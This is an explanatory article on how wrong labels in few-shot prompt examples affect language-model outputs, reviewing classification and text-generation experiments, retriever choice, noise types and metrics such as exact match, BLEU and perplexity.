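# Wrong examples in few-shot prompts: their effect on generated text and the limits of filtering

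## Worked examples in a prompt, and what it means for them to be wrong

In in-context learning, the prompt given to a language model contains worked examples of a task, and the model's weights do not change. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, and writes by choosing one token after another. When that text is a series of questions and answers followed by a new question, an answer in the same form is a likely continuation. A prompt with examples is called a few-shot prompt, and one without them is called a zero-shot prompt (Google Cloud, *Include few-shot examples*).

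Few-shot prompting became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and is still in everyday use. Anthropic's guide to its current Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, lists examples among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of an output, and recommends making them relevant and diverse.

Each worked example, or demonstration, pairs an input with an output, which is called its label or annotation. In question answering the label is an answer; in coding tasks it may be a shell command or a database query. Most research on in-context learning has assumed that the labels are correct. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption for tasks in which the model writes free text, and *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended the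 work to pools of demonstrations in which most labels are wrong. The main experiments in both papers used Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, so their scores describe models of that generation.

### From a pool of examples to a prompt

The demonstrations usually come from a demonstration pool, a dataset of input-output pairs. For each new query, a rule called a retriever picks K pairs from the pool. A program joins these pairs and the query into one string, and the model continues the string. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, put a line break between examples and let GPT-3 write until it produced a line break of its own. In symbols, the model draws its output from

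$$y_{\text{test}} \sim P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x_{\text{test}})$$

where each x is an input, each y is a label, and the sign ~ stands for a decoding rule, such as always taking the most probable token. The labels enter the condition on the same footing as the inputs. If one of them is wrong, the model computes its probabilities from the wrong text, and nothing in the string marks the error.

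The simplest retriever, Random, draws K pairs without regard to the query. Its results depend on which pairs it draws. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative using five different random sets of examples, accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%.

"What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?" proposed a more selective rule, which later papers call TopK. The rule uses an encoder, a neural network that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings are near each other. TopK picks the K examples from the pool whose input vectors are nearest to the query's. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers, GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the ten nearest examples in its prompt and 31% with the ten farthest.

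The examples nearest to a query may be near-duplicates, in which case the second adds little to the first. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a determinantal point process (DPP), which scores a whole set of examples at once. The score is the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the examples, multiplied by the square of each example's relevance to the query. The determinant falls towards zero as two examples become alike. For two examples represented by vectors of length one with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which gives 0.19 at s = 0.9 and 0.84 at s = 0.4. Two near-duplicates (s = 0.9), each with relevance 0.9, score 0.12. A more varied pair (s = 0.4) with relevances of 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.33, so it ranks higher even though one of its members is less relevant to the query.

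Searching every possible set would take far too long, so Ye and colleagues shortlisted perhaps 100 near neighbours, then added examples one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the score most. They also trained the encoder for this purpose. Gao and colleagues used the variant without this training, with a standard BERT encoder.

As used in the noise experiments, Random, TopK and DPP all select examples by their inputs alone, so a wrong label does not make an example less likely to enter the prompt. Retrieving closer questions does not by itself make their answers more likely to be correct.

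### Irrelevant and relevant noise

In this literature "noise" means wrong labels, and Gao and colleagues divide it by whether the wrong label is related to the input. Their main example comes from SciQ, a set of science questions with short supporting passages. The passage in the demonstration explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and the question asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The correct label is "Cells". Irrelevant noise replaces it with a label unrelated to the input, here "Earth", while relevant noise uses a related and plausible wrong answer, here "tissues", a word from the passage.

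They then gave Llama-2-7B a new passage, which states that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and asked for the smallest structural and functional units of all living organisms. The model answered "Cells" when the label in the demonstration was "Cells", "Earth" when it was "Earth", and "tissues" when it was "tissues", although the new passage contained the right answer every time. The model could have produced the first answer by reading the passage or by copying the label, because the demonstration question and the new question have the same correct answer, but the other two answers are hard to explain except by copying.

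A model can repeat the mistake in a wrong label without copying the label word for word. In a database example, the demonstration asks for the height of Montana's highest point, but the label is a query that lists Montana's cities. When asked about Alabama's highest point, the model wrote a query that lists Alabama's cities. A wrong label does not always do harm. On a question about a charitable fund connected with the Super Bowl, the model answered correctly after the demonstration with the wrong label "tissues", and incorrectly after a correct demonstration on another subject. These are single examples; the measured losses, which a later section covers, come from test sets of 253 to 1,213 questions.

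Researchers often pay crowd workers to write the outputs, or have a model such as GPT-4 write them, and either can introduce wrong labels. A crowd worker who slips may enter something unrelated to the question, which is irrelevant noise. An annotator or model that lacks the necessary knowledge tends to produce a plausible error, which is relevant noise. Gao and colleagues consider relevant noise more realistic for this reason.

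Such errors are common in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two widely used benchmarks with an AI agent that flagged suspect examples and human experts who made every final decision. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow whose answers were public. In one case the annotators had swapped longitude and latitude. In another they had counted enrolment from kindergarten onwards when the question asked about grades 1 to 12. Both are the most plausible kind of relevant noise, because the query looks right but answers a slightly different question.

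The share of plainly wrong queries may be lower than these rates, because the audit also counted ambiguous questions as errors. The rates also come from benchmarks for testing systems rather than from demonstration pools. Still, BIRD's creators used double-blind annotation with expert review, and a team assembling examples for its own prompts will often take less care.

The noise experiments create errors artificially by taking a correctly labeled dataset and replacing each label with a fixed probability. For relevant noise, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write related but false outputs. They describe irrelevant noise in two ways, as random words that do not occur in the original pair and as an output taken from a different task. Their printed examples, such as "Crude Oil" as the date when the internet became public, look more like the second. Liang and colleagues followed the same procedure,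 so the two sets of results are easier to compare, but both are affected by whatever is artificial about it.

### Wrong examples in the pool and in the prompt

The noise ratio, r, is the share of examples in the pool with wrong labels. Each prompt contains only K examples from the pool, and the number of wrong ones varies from query to query. If errors are independent, the probability that a prompt contains at least one wrong example is 1 − (1 − r)^K. The table gives this probability for noise ratios and prompt sizes that Gao and colleagues tested.

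| Noise ratio of the pool | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| 60% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |

A pool that is 80% correct therefore puts at least one wrong example into most four-example prompts. Exactly one example is wrong in 41% of such prompts, two are wrong in 15%, and three or four are wrong in about 3%. At a noise ratio of 40%, most of the pool is still correct, but 18% of four-example prompts contain more wrong examples than correct ones. Raising K leaves the expected share of wrong examples at r but makes an entirely correct prompt rarer. Whether that hurts depends on whether a single bad example misleads a model or the model follows the majority, which only experiments can settle.

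Errors in the simulations are independent because the experimenters corrupt each label separately, but real errors may cluster. Jin and Zhu found that mistakes recurred in patterns, which their experts used to look for further cases. If similar questions share a mistake, TopK will tend to fetch several wrong examples together. Fewer prompts would then contain an error than the table indicates, but the affected prompts would contain more errors.

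### Free text instead of class names

Much of the earlier work on wrong demonstrations concerned classification, where each label comes from a short list. With two classes, a wrong label can only be the other class. In the noise experiment in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025), for example, the researchers flip the labels of a randomly chosen percentage of the examples.

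A prompt full of flipped labels can still show the model which classes exist, because each label is a permitted answer in the right form. The usual way of obtaining the answer also helps keep outputs valid. Ye and colleagues, for instance, had the model compute the likelihood of each option and took the most likely one, so every output was a valid class. Blind guessing between two equally common classes would then be right half the time.

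Generation has no short list of possible answers, so the label and the output can each be any string of any length. The wrong label "Earth" gives no hint of what an answer about organs should look like, and a model that outputs it has no chance of being right by luck. The lack of a fixed list also makes errors harder to find. In classification, similar inputs often belong to the same class, so a label that differs from its neighbours' labels is suspect. In a free-text pool, similar questions usually have different correct answers, as with the capitals of Peru and Chile, so a difference between their labels is not evidence of an error.

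### Exact match, BLEU and perplexity

The standard score for short answers is exact match, the percentage of generated answers identical to a reference answer. Liu and colleagues compare the strings after removing articles and punctuation, so "the cell" matches "cell", but "cells" does not. Even a correct paraphrase counts as a failure. Gao and colleagues use exact match for their four question-answering and reading datasets.

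They report BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, for their two code datasets. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences an output shares with a reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. It runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. It gives partial credit but does not check whether the code works. A command that finds files of exactly 1,000 kilobytes differs by one character from one that finds larger files, and a query for the wrong column can share most of its text with the right query. BLEU can therefore understate the damage from plausible errors in code. Averages over all six datasets combine the two scales, so they are best read as comparisons between conditions, not as percentages of correct answers.

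Perplexity applies to text that already exists, and measures how unexpected that text is to a model. For a sequence z of n tokens it is

$$\text{Perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose that a sequence has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4: on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a less expected last token, with probability 1/64, takes the place of the original one, the perplexity rises to 8.

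Gao and colleagues compute perplexity over the input and the label together, which dilutes the effect of a short label. In a 30-token example with a one-token label, a drop in the label's probability from 1/8 to 1/64 raises the perplexity by only about 7%. Liang and colleagues average the negative log-probability of the label's tokens alone, given the input, and call the result the per-token loss. The same drop doubles this loss, from 2.08 to 4.16.

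Wrong labels tend to have higher perplexity than correct ones, so researchers have tried to use perplexity as a filter. But perplexity also depends on the subject. Gao and colleagues point out that a correct answer to a mathematical question can have a higher perplexity than a wrong answer to a question about daily life.

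## Experiments on classification: when wrong labels matter little and when they matter

Experiments disagree about how much wrong labels in few-shot prompts lower a model's scores. In early experiments, reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with random ones, and the models' scores barely fell. Later studies found large losses, sometimes on the same datasets. Differences in how much a model gets from the labels explain much of this disagreement, because wrong labels do little harm when the model gets little from correct ones.

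### Random labels in place of correct ones

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They used 26 datasets in which the model picks an answer from a list. Sixteen were for classification, such as detecting hate speech, and 10 had multiple-choice questions. They tested the two largest models on only six of the 26 datasets. They compared prompts without examples, prompts with 16 correctly labeled examples, and prompts with 16 examples whose labels were each chosen at random from the permitted answers. They drew the examples at random from the training data.

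The paper counts 12 models because it uses each of the six language models in two ways. The direct method, which is the usual one, picks the label y that is most likely given the input x, using P(y | x). The channel method instead picks the label under which the input is most likely, using P(x | y).

Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 1.7 points in multiple choice and 2.6 points in classification. Classification was scored by macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The score of MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on few-shot prompts, fell by less than one point.

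However, all three classification datasets on which GPT-3 ran have two classes, so a random label is correct about half the time. Min and colleagues therefore also tested MetaICL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with fixed shares of correct labels, down to zero. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept on classification tasks 92% of the benefit of having examples, and on multiple choice it kept all of it. GPT-J kept 97% on multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points on classification, where it still did better than with no examples.

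If the labels can all be wrong, the benefit must come from something else in the examples. Min and colleagues named three candidates: the label space (which answers are possible), the distribution of inputs (what kind of text to expect) and the format (an input followed by a label). They then removed each in turn:

- **Inputs.** Random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, in place of the real inputs, cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four combinations of model and method.
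- **Label space.** Random English words, in place of the permitted answers, cost 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Under the channel method they cost at most 2, probably because that method never has to produce a label.
- **Format.** Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples, or worse.

On this account, the model has already learned the task from its training text, where glowing reviews appear near words like "positive", and the examples mainly help it recognise which task to perform. Min and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may fail if the model has not already learned how a task's inputs relate to its labels.

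### Measuring sensitivity to wrong labels

Averages over many datasets can hide large differences between them. In Min and colleagues' own results, random labels cost GPT-J nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news. Yoo and colleagues looked at datasets one by one in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), using GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to each set of results:

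$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here y is accuracy and s is the percentage of examples with correct labels. The slope β₁, called sensitivity, is how many points accuracy falls for each point that s falls. It averaged 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 31 points. Sensitivity reached 0.815 on a dataset of hate speech from a white supremacist forum, and was slightly negative on a few datasets, where wrong labels helped a little.

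Their second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER), asks how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{GT}} - y_{\text{RL}}}{y_{\text{GT}} - y_{\emptyset}}$$

The three scores are for correct labels (GT), random labels (RL) and no examples (∅). Suppose a model scores 80% with correct labels, 70% with random ones and 50% with no examples. The ratio is 10/30, so a third of the benefit depends on correct labels.

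Different definitions of a wrong label explain only part of the gap between the two studies' results. On a two-class task, random labelling halves the share of correct labels, so a slope of 0.309 implies a loss of about 15 points, far above Min and colleagues' average of 2.6. Yoo and colleagues traced part of the gap to seemingly minor choices of method, metric and datasets. Random labels did little damage with the channel method, macro-F1 and five of the datasets, but much more with the direct method, plain accuracy and all 17 datasets.

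They also found that on nearly all the tasks with a sensitivity below 0.1, the model did little better than guessing, even with correct labels. This weakens the case for robustness, because a model that learns nothing from correct examples will not do worse when the labels are wrong. Other results fit this pattern. Sensitivity and accuracy with correct labels both rose as the number of examples went from 1 to 16. A more detailed task description in the prompt lowered sensitivity without lowering accuracy, presumably because the model could then also use the description to work out the task.

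Flipping labels in an unbalanced dataset also changes how often each class appears in the prompt, which alone can shift a model's answers. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the classes in the prompts for such datasets, average sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, found similar losses on six datasets with 16 examples per prompt. GPT-J's average macro-F1 fell from 47.3 with correct labels to 42.0, 36.3, 30.9 and 29.4 when 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels were wrong. This was a loss of 17.9 points, compared with 8.5 for GPT-2 Large and 6.5 for GPT-2 XL, which lies between the other two in size. They concluded from the difference between GPT-J and GPT-2 Large that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels, but GPT-2 XL does not fit this pattern, and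 three models are too few to establish a trend. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same examples. GPT-J then lost 19.4 points, so wrong labels in the prompt harmed this model almost as much as training on them.

### Learning a reversed rule

Labels that are all wrong in the same way still follow a rule. If every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model could learn the reversed rule and apply it to new reviews. Its accuracy against the true labels would then be close to zero, which would show that it had learned from the examples.

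Jerry Wei and colleagues studied such flipped labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). Krishna Kumar's summary of their finding, in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), is that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the reversed rule, but smaller ones could not. The smaller models stayed closer to the correct labels because they were worse at learning from the prompt, so robustness to wrong labels is not necessarily a sign of a good model.

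Krishna Kumar ran a similar test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight correct examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly on SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. With eight flipped examples, it classified 47.4% correctly and followed the reversed rule for the other 52.6%. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, flipped examples reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of answers followed the reversed rule and about 35% matched neither rule.

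Krishna Kumar's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, deserves less weight because the measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. Those two labels always differ, so no model could score above zero. The conclusion that small models cannot learn the reversed rule also goes further than the experiment, which stopped at eight examples. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered scores by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, so the effect was still growing. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the flipped examples.

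### DeepSeek-R1 and the share of wrong examples

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave it 32 examples from SST-2, 16 for each label, and varied how many were wrong. They drew new examples for each of 100 test sentences and gave no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

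| Share of examples mislabelled | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

When every label was flipped, the model gave the reversed answer 94% of the time. It had learned the reversed rule, which Krishna Kumar's smaller models had not. The two experiments differ in model size, reasoning, number of examples and instructions, so they cannot show which of these caused the different results.

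A straight line fitted to these five accuracies has a slope of 0.99, more than three times the average that Yoo and colleagues found for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but it fits the results badly. Accuracy fell by 4 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 25%, and by 44 points as it rose from 50% to 75%. The model largely ignored the wrong labels while most labels were correct, and largely followed them once most were wrong. At 50% the labels carry no information about sentiment, so the 74% accuracy probably reflects what the model had already learned about the words "Positive" and "Negative". With 100 test sentences, that score has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

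The model's reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels contradicted the obvious meaning of the reviews, so that neither the normal rule nor the reversed one fitted all the examples. In one case the model considered that the labels might be reversed, rejected the idea, and settled on a rule based on whether the number of letter e's in the review was odd or even. Longer reasoning did not lead it to the simplest explanation, that some of the labels were mistakes. Without an instruction, the model also had little reason to prefer sentiment to whatever rule the examples suggested, so the test measures how it follows examples more than how it resists errors in an ordinary, well-described task.

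### Prompts in which every example has the same label

The mix of labels in a prompt matters as well as the number of errors. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. The main task was to match short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", to "dog" or "cat". When every label was "cat" and the right answer was "dog", six base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12%. With balanced labels, they scored between 51% and 86%.

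In a version with four animals, eight identical labels reduced accuracy to 0% in all three models that Liu tested. Random labels left it at 45% to 73%, compared with 78% to 92% for balanced, correct labels. Random labels did far less harm than identical ones, even though a random label on a four-way task is wrong three times out of four. However, a random set usually includes the right answer among its labels.

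Liu's explanation is that the model treats the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers. To test this, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models assigned 42% to 67% of their probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog". This result makes Min and colleagues' point about label space more specific by showing that examples with the wrong set of answers can rule out the right one.

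Small changes to the prompt can also weaken or remove the effect. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0% when all eight labels were "cat" and 42% when seven were. A single corrective example immediately before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt made no difference. The test sets were small and the tasks simple. The standard chat format also reduced the gap to 18 points in one instruction-trained model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the findings are best read as a warning about base models and plain prompts.

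### How the retriever changes the effect of noise

Liu warns that a retriever may fill a prompt with examples that share a label. TopK is prone to this in classification because similar inputs often share a class. This helps when the labels are correct, since the examples point to the right answer, but wrong labels can lead the model to the wrong one.

Gao and colleagues compared retrievers directly by adding label noise to SST-2 and AG News and measuring the accuracy of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters). On AG News they tried both symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any other class, and asymmetric noise, in which some wrong classes are more likely than others. Noise barely reduced accuracy under Random but caused clear losses under TopK and DPP. When they replaced retrieved examples whose class differed from that of their nearest neighbours, accuracy under TopK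 and DPP improved markedly, which suggests that mislabelled neighbours had caused much of the loss.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that TopK retrieves five examples that all truly belong to the query's class, and that the model outputs their most common label. With two classes and independent label errors, the model is right 94% of the time at a noise ratio of 20%, 68% at 40% and 32% at 60%. If Random instead draws the five examples from two equally common classes, their most common label gives no information about the query's class, even when every label is correct. A model that does well with these examples must be relying on something else, such as what it learned in training, so noise removes little of the information it uses.

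The way examples were chosen explains part of the conflict in the literature. Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, and Gao and colleagues also found little harm from wrong labels in that condition. Min and colleagues' result therefore does not show that wrong labels are harmless when a retriever selects similar examples. But Yoo and colleagues and Marjanović and colleagues also used random examples and found large losses. The scoring method, the choice of datasets and the model's ability to learn from the prompt are more likely explanations for those losses. GPT-Neo is also a weak model, and may have gained so little from random examples that wrong labels could not reduce its performance much.

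### What carries over to free text

Min and colleagues suspected that correct outputs might be unnecessary in generation too, but they left the question open because it is hard to test fairly. A fair test needs wrong outputs that don't match their inputs but still look typical of the task. Relevant noise comes closer to meeting this requirement than irrelevant noise. If their account holds for free text, plausible wrong answers should do less damage than unrelated ones, because they still show the model what kind of answer to give.

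One of Liu's experiments came slightly closer to free text by using the two-word labels "very positive" and "very negative". Three models assigned a probability of 74% to 98% to "very" as the first word, compared with almost zero when the prompt had no examples. When all the examples had the same polarity, the second word tended to match it. The models picked up both the form and the content of the labels, so a wrong free-text example could teach both a useful format and a false answer.

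The size of these losses does not carry over to free-text answers. In classification, if 24 of 32 labels are correct and fit the same simple rule, a model can discount the other eight, as DeepSeek-R1 mostly did. Correct free-text answers form no such majority because they usually differ from question to question. Wrong free-text answers don't usually form a reversed rule either, so near-total reversals like DeepSeek-R1's are unlikely. But Liu's experiment with nonsense words shows that wrong labels can keep a model from giving the right answer even when they follow no common rule.

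Random selection of examples does not reliably protect against noise. It protected GPT-Neo in classification, but when Gao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on question answering and code, irrelevant noise greatly reduced performance under Random as well as under TopK and DPP.

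## Experiments on short answers and code: how losses grow with the share of wrong examples

In generation tasks, wrong examples lower scores substantially, and the losses grow with the share of wrong examples in the pool. The main evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who added wrong labels to the pools of six datasets and scored what Llama-2-7B wrote. *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* adds measurements on four of the same datasets, with noise ratios of up to 80%. The scores below are for unfiltered prompting, where retrieved examples go into the prompt unchecked.

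### Losses at 20%, 40% and 60% noise

Two of the six datasets, NQ (Natural Questions) and WebQ (WebQuestions), consist of questions that people typed into Google, with short answers and no supporting text. SQuAD and SCIQ include a passage with each question. The task in GeoQuery is to write database queries about American geography, and the task in NL2Bash is to write Linux commands.

Gao and colleagues set the pool size at 20,000 examples, but only NQ and SQuAD are large enough to fill it. SCIQ has 6,059 training examples, NL2Bash 5,000, WebQ 1,261 and GeoQuery 530. They gave each label in the pool a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. For each test question, a retriever picked four examples from the pool, and the chat version of Llama-2-7B wrote an answer. The table gives their results for TopK, averaged over three runs. Scores are BLEU for the two code datasets, NL2Bash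 and GeoQuery, and exact match for the other four.

| Dataset | No noise | 20% irrelevant | 40% irrelevant | 60% irrelevant | 60% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 20.25 | 13.95 | 9.97 | 5.90 | 8.50 |
| WebQ | 30.16 | 22.52 | 14.52 | 8.00 | 18.88 |
| SQuAD | 56.97 | 51.83 | 42.83 | 29.10 | 41.37 |
| SCIQ | 68.62 | 59.59 | 45.77 | 29.31 | 49.47 |
| GeoQuery | 44.17 | 27.28 | 17.49 | 9.96 | 34.90 |
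| NL2Bash | 35.71 | 27.40 | 20.00 | 9.95 | 27.48 |

At 60% irrelevant noise, the scores were between 23% and 51% of their clean level. SQuAD and SCIQ, the datasets with passages, kept the largest share of their clean scores. Their losses also started small and then grew. SCIQ lost 9.0 points as noise rose from 0% to 20%, 13.8 points from 20% to 40%, and 16.5 points from 40% to 60%. GeoQuery lost 16.9 points between 0% and 20%. A likely reason is that a model misled by one example can still find the answer in a passage, while on GeoQuery it has to learn the names of tables and columns from the examples themselves.

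Judging by these figures, a single wrong example does not always spoil an answer. If it did, a four-example prompt would keep only 41% of its clean score at 20% noise, because only 41% of prompts would have no wrong example. All six datasets kept more than that, from 62% on GeoQuery to 91% on SQuAD. If the model instead followed the majority of its examples and guessed when they were evenly split, it would keep about 90%, 65% and 35% of its score at the three noise ratios. SCIQ is close to this, with 87%, 67% and 43%, while NQ loses more, keeping 69%, 49% and 29%. Even the SCIQ match does not hold when the number of examples changes.

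### Plausible and unrelated wrong answers

In the main results, relevant noise did less damage than irrelevant noise in all 54 comparisons, which cover six datasets, three retrievers and three noise ratios. Min and colleagues' account of classification predicts this result for free text. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that a plausible wrong answer can help the model recognise the task.

In two of their sample outputs for code, where the label gives no such help, the model stopped writing code altogether. After a GeoQuery example with the label "more than 900 million", it wrote a badly formed English question about Alabama instead of a database query. After an NL2Bash example with the name of an Arizona government department as its label, it answered "3 files".

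On GeoQuery with random examples, relevant noise lowers the BLEU score only slightly, from 27.97 with a clean pool to 26.25 when 60% of the labels are wrong. A random example is usually unrelated to the test question, so even its correct label mainly shows the syntax and table names, which a plausible wrong label shows too. BLEU also gives partial credit, which may hide some of the damage.

Relevant noise still lowers scores on the other datasets. SCIQ with TopK lost 19 points at 60% noise, and NQ lost more than half its score. With two examples per prompt instead of four, relevant noise even lowered scores more than irrelevant noise did on NQ with TopK at the 20% and 40% levels, though by less than one point.

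In classification, plausible errors can do more harm than random ones. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested this with 30% of the pool mislabelled. Wrong labels drawn evenly from all the other classes lowered the score by 3.9 points, while wrong labels drawn from the three classes most similar to the correct one lowered it by 7.0. With labels from the similar classes, prompts with examples were no longer clearly better than a prompt without any.

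The two results are compatible. In classification, every wrong label is a permitted answer, so both kinds of noise show the format equally well and differ only in how misleading their content is. In generation, an unrelated label also gives the wrong format. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* also found that wrong labels lowered performance by 13.2 points more when they all named the same rival class than when they were spread across classes. Wrong free-text answers seldom agree in this way, which may be another reason plausible errors are less harmful in generation.

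### When more examples do harm

Adding examples to a prompt usually helps when their labels are correct. On SQuAD with random selection, the score without noise rose from 45.07 with two examples to 56.50 with four and 58.70 with eight. At 60% irrelevant noise, it fell from 27.60 with two examples to 26.20 with four and 11.03 with eight. At 20% noise, four examples scored highest, at 50.00, compared with 41.13 for two and 46.63 for eight.

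On SCIQ with TopK and 60% irrelevant noise, the model kept 62% of its clean score with two examples, 43% with four and 19% with eight. The expected share of wrong examples is the same at every prompt size, so the share alone cannot explain these losses. The majority rule also fails at 40% noise. Most of the pool is still correct at that level, so a model that followed the majority should do better with eight examples than with four, but on SCIQ the share of the clean score that it kept fell from 67% to 45%. The number of wrong examples evidently matters too, perhaps because four or five unrelated answers look more like a pattern to continue than one or two do.

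Gao and colleagues conclude that eight examples generally do worse than two under noise, but their TopK results at the 60% noise level support this only for irrelevant noise. There, eight examples scored lower than two on all six datasets. With relevant noise, eight examples scored higher on five of the six, although the difference was less than one point on SQuAD and GeoQuery. On WebQ the score rose from 11.52 with two examples to 19.50 with eight. The exception was SCIQ, where it fell from 54.54 to 35.32.

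SCIQ may differ because it gains little from extra examples. Its clean score with TopK was 65.17 with two examples and 68.91 with eight, so the extra examples could add little information but still brought in more wrong answers. On WebQ the clean score rose from 20.04 to 33.52, so extra examples were worth having even when many were wrong. When a pool may contain wrong labels, the safe number of examples therefore depends on how many labels seem wrong and how much the task gains from examples.

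### How noise cancels the advantage of better retrievers

With clean pools and four examples, average scores over the six datasets were 35.9 for Random, 42.6 for TopK and 43.0 for DPP. At 60% irrelevant noise they fell to 14.4, 15.4 and 14.9, so the advantage of TopK and DPP over Random shrank from about seven points to one or less.

Results differed widely between the datasets behind these averages. TopK had little advantage over Random at any noise level on SQuAD and SCIQ, where the passage matters more than the choice of examples. On GeoQuery it scored 16.2 points higher than Random with a clean pool, about the same at 40% irrelevant noise, and 4.1 points lower at 60%. Similar questions in GeoQuery have similar queries, so a correct neighbour is almost a template for the answer. A neighbour with an unrelated label doesn't help in this way, and the model may be more likely to copy that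 label because the two questions are so similar.

With relevant noise, TopK and DPP kept more of their advantage over Random. At 60% noise, they still led by two to three points on average. On GeoQuery, TopK scored 34.90 when 60% of the labels were wrong but plausible, well above Random with a clean pool. Choosing similar examples can therefore help more than having correct labels, at least when the errors are mild and the score gives partial credit.

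### Other models

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on other open models from 2022 and 2023. Llama-2-13B's average score across the datasets fell from 45.13 with clean labels to 18.93 at 60% irrelevant noise. Mistral-7B's fell from 34.89 to 19.24, which left it slightly ahead of Llama-2-13B after trailing by ten points.

The 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameter versions of OPT, an older series of models from Meta, scored 13.06, 15.30 and 23.46 with clean labels, and 5.95, 7.01 and 7.68 at 60% irrelevant noise. The irrelevant noise removed most of the benefit of a larger model. The larger models lost more points largely because they had gained more from correct examples, as in the classification experiments. At 60% relevant noise, the scores were 10.42, 11.86 and 14.95, with wider gaps between sizes than under irrelevant noise.

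### Pools with very few or very many errors

At a noise ratio of 5%, about 19% of four-example prompts contain at least one wrong example. Gao and colleagues tested ratios of 5%, 10% and 15% on the four question-answering and reading datasets and plotted the results without printing the scores. They report that their filter already helped at 5%, but this is weak evidence that a few errors do harm, because the filter also raised some scores when the pool had no added noise. With TopK, raising irrelevant noise from 0% to 20% lowered scores on these datasets by an average of seven points. If the loss grew evenly, 5% noise would lower scores by a little under two points, which is hard to detect on test sets of about 1,000 questions.

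They also tested noise ratios from 60% to 90% on the same four datasets. With TopK, the average score was 44.0 with clean labels. Irrelevant noise reduced it to 18.08 at the 60% level and 6.25 at 90%. Relevant noise, which consists of plausible errors, reduced it to 29.55 and 21.21 at the same levels. At 90% noise, about two-thirds of four-example prompts contain no correct example, yet with relevant noise the model kept almost half its clean score, so it must have answered many questions correctly from prompts with only wrong examples.

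### Code with wrong examples and with no examples

One way to judge a noisy prompt is to check whether it still does better than a prompt with no examples. On the two code datasets, Llama-2-7B had an average BLEU score of 7.46 without examples, 10.06 with an instruction to reason step by step, and 39.94 with four clean examples chosen by TopK. The large gain from examples is expected, since without them the prompt doesn't give GeoQuery's table names.

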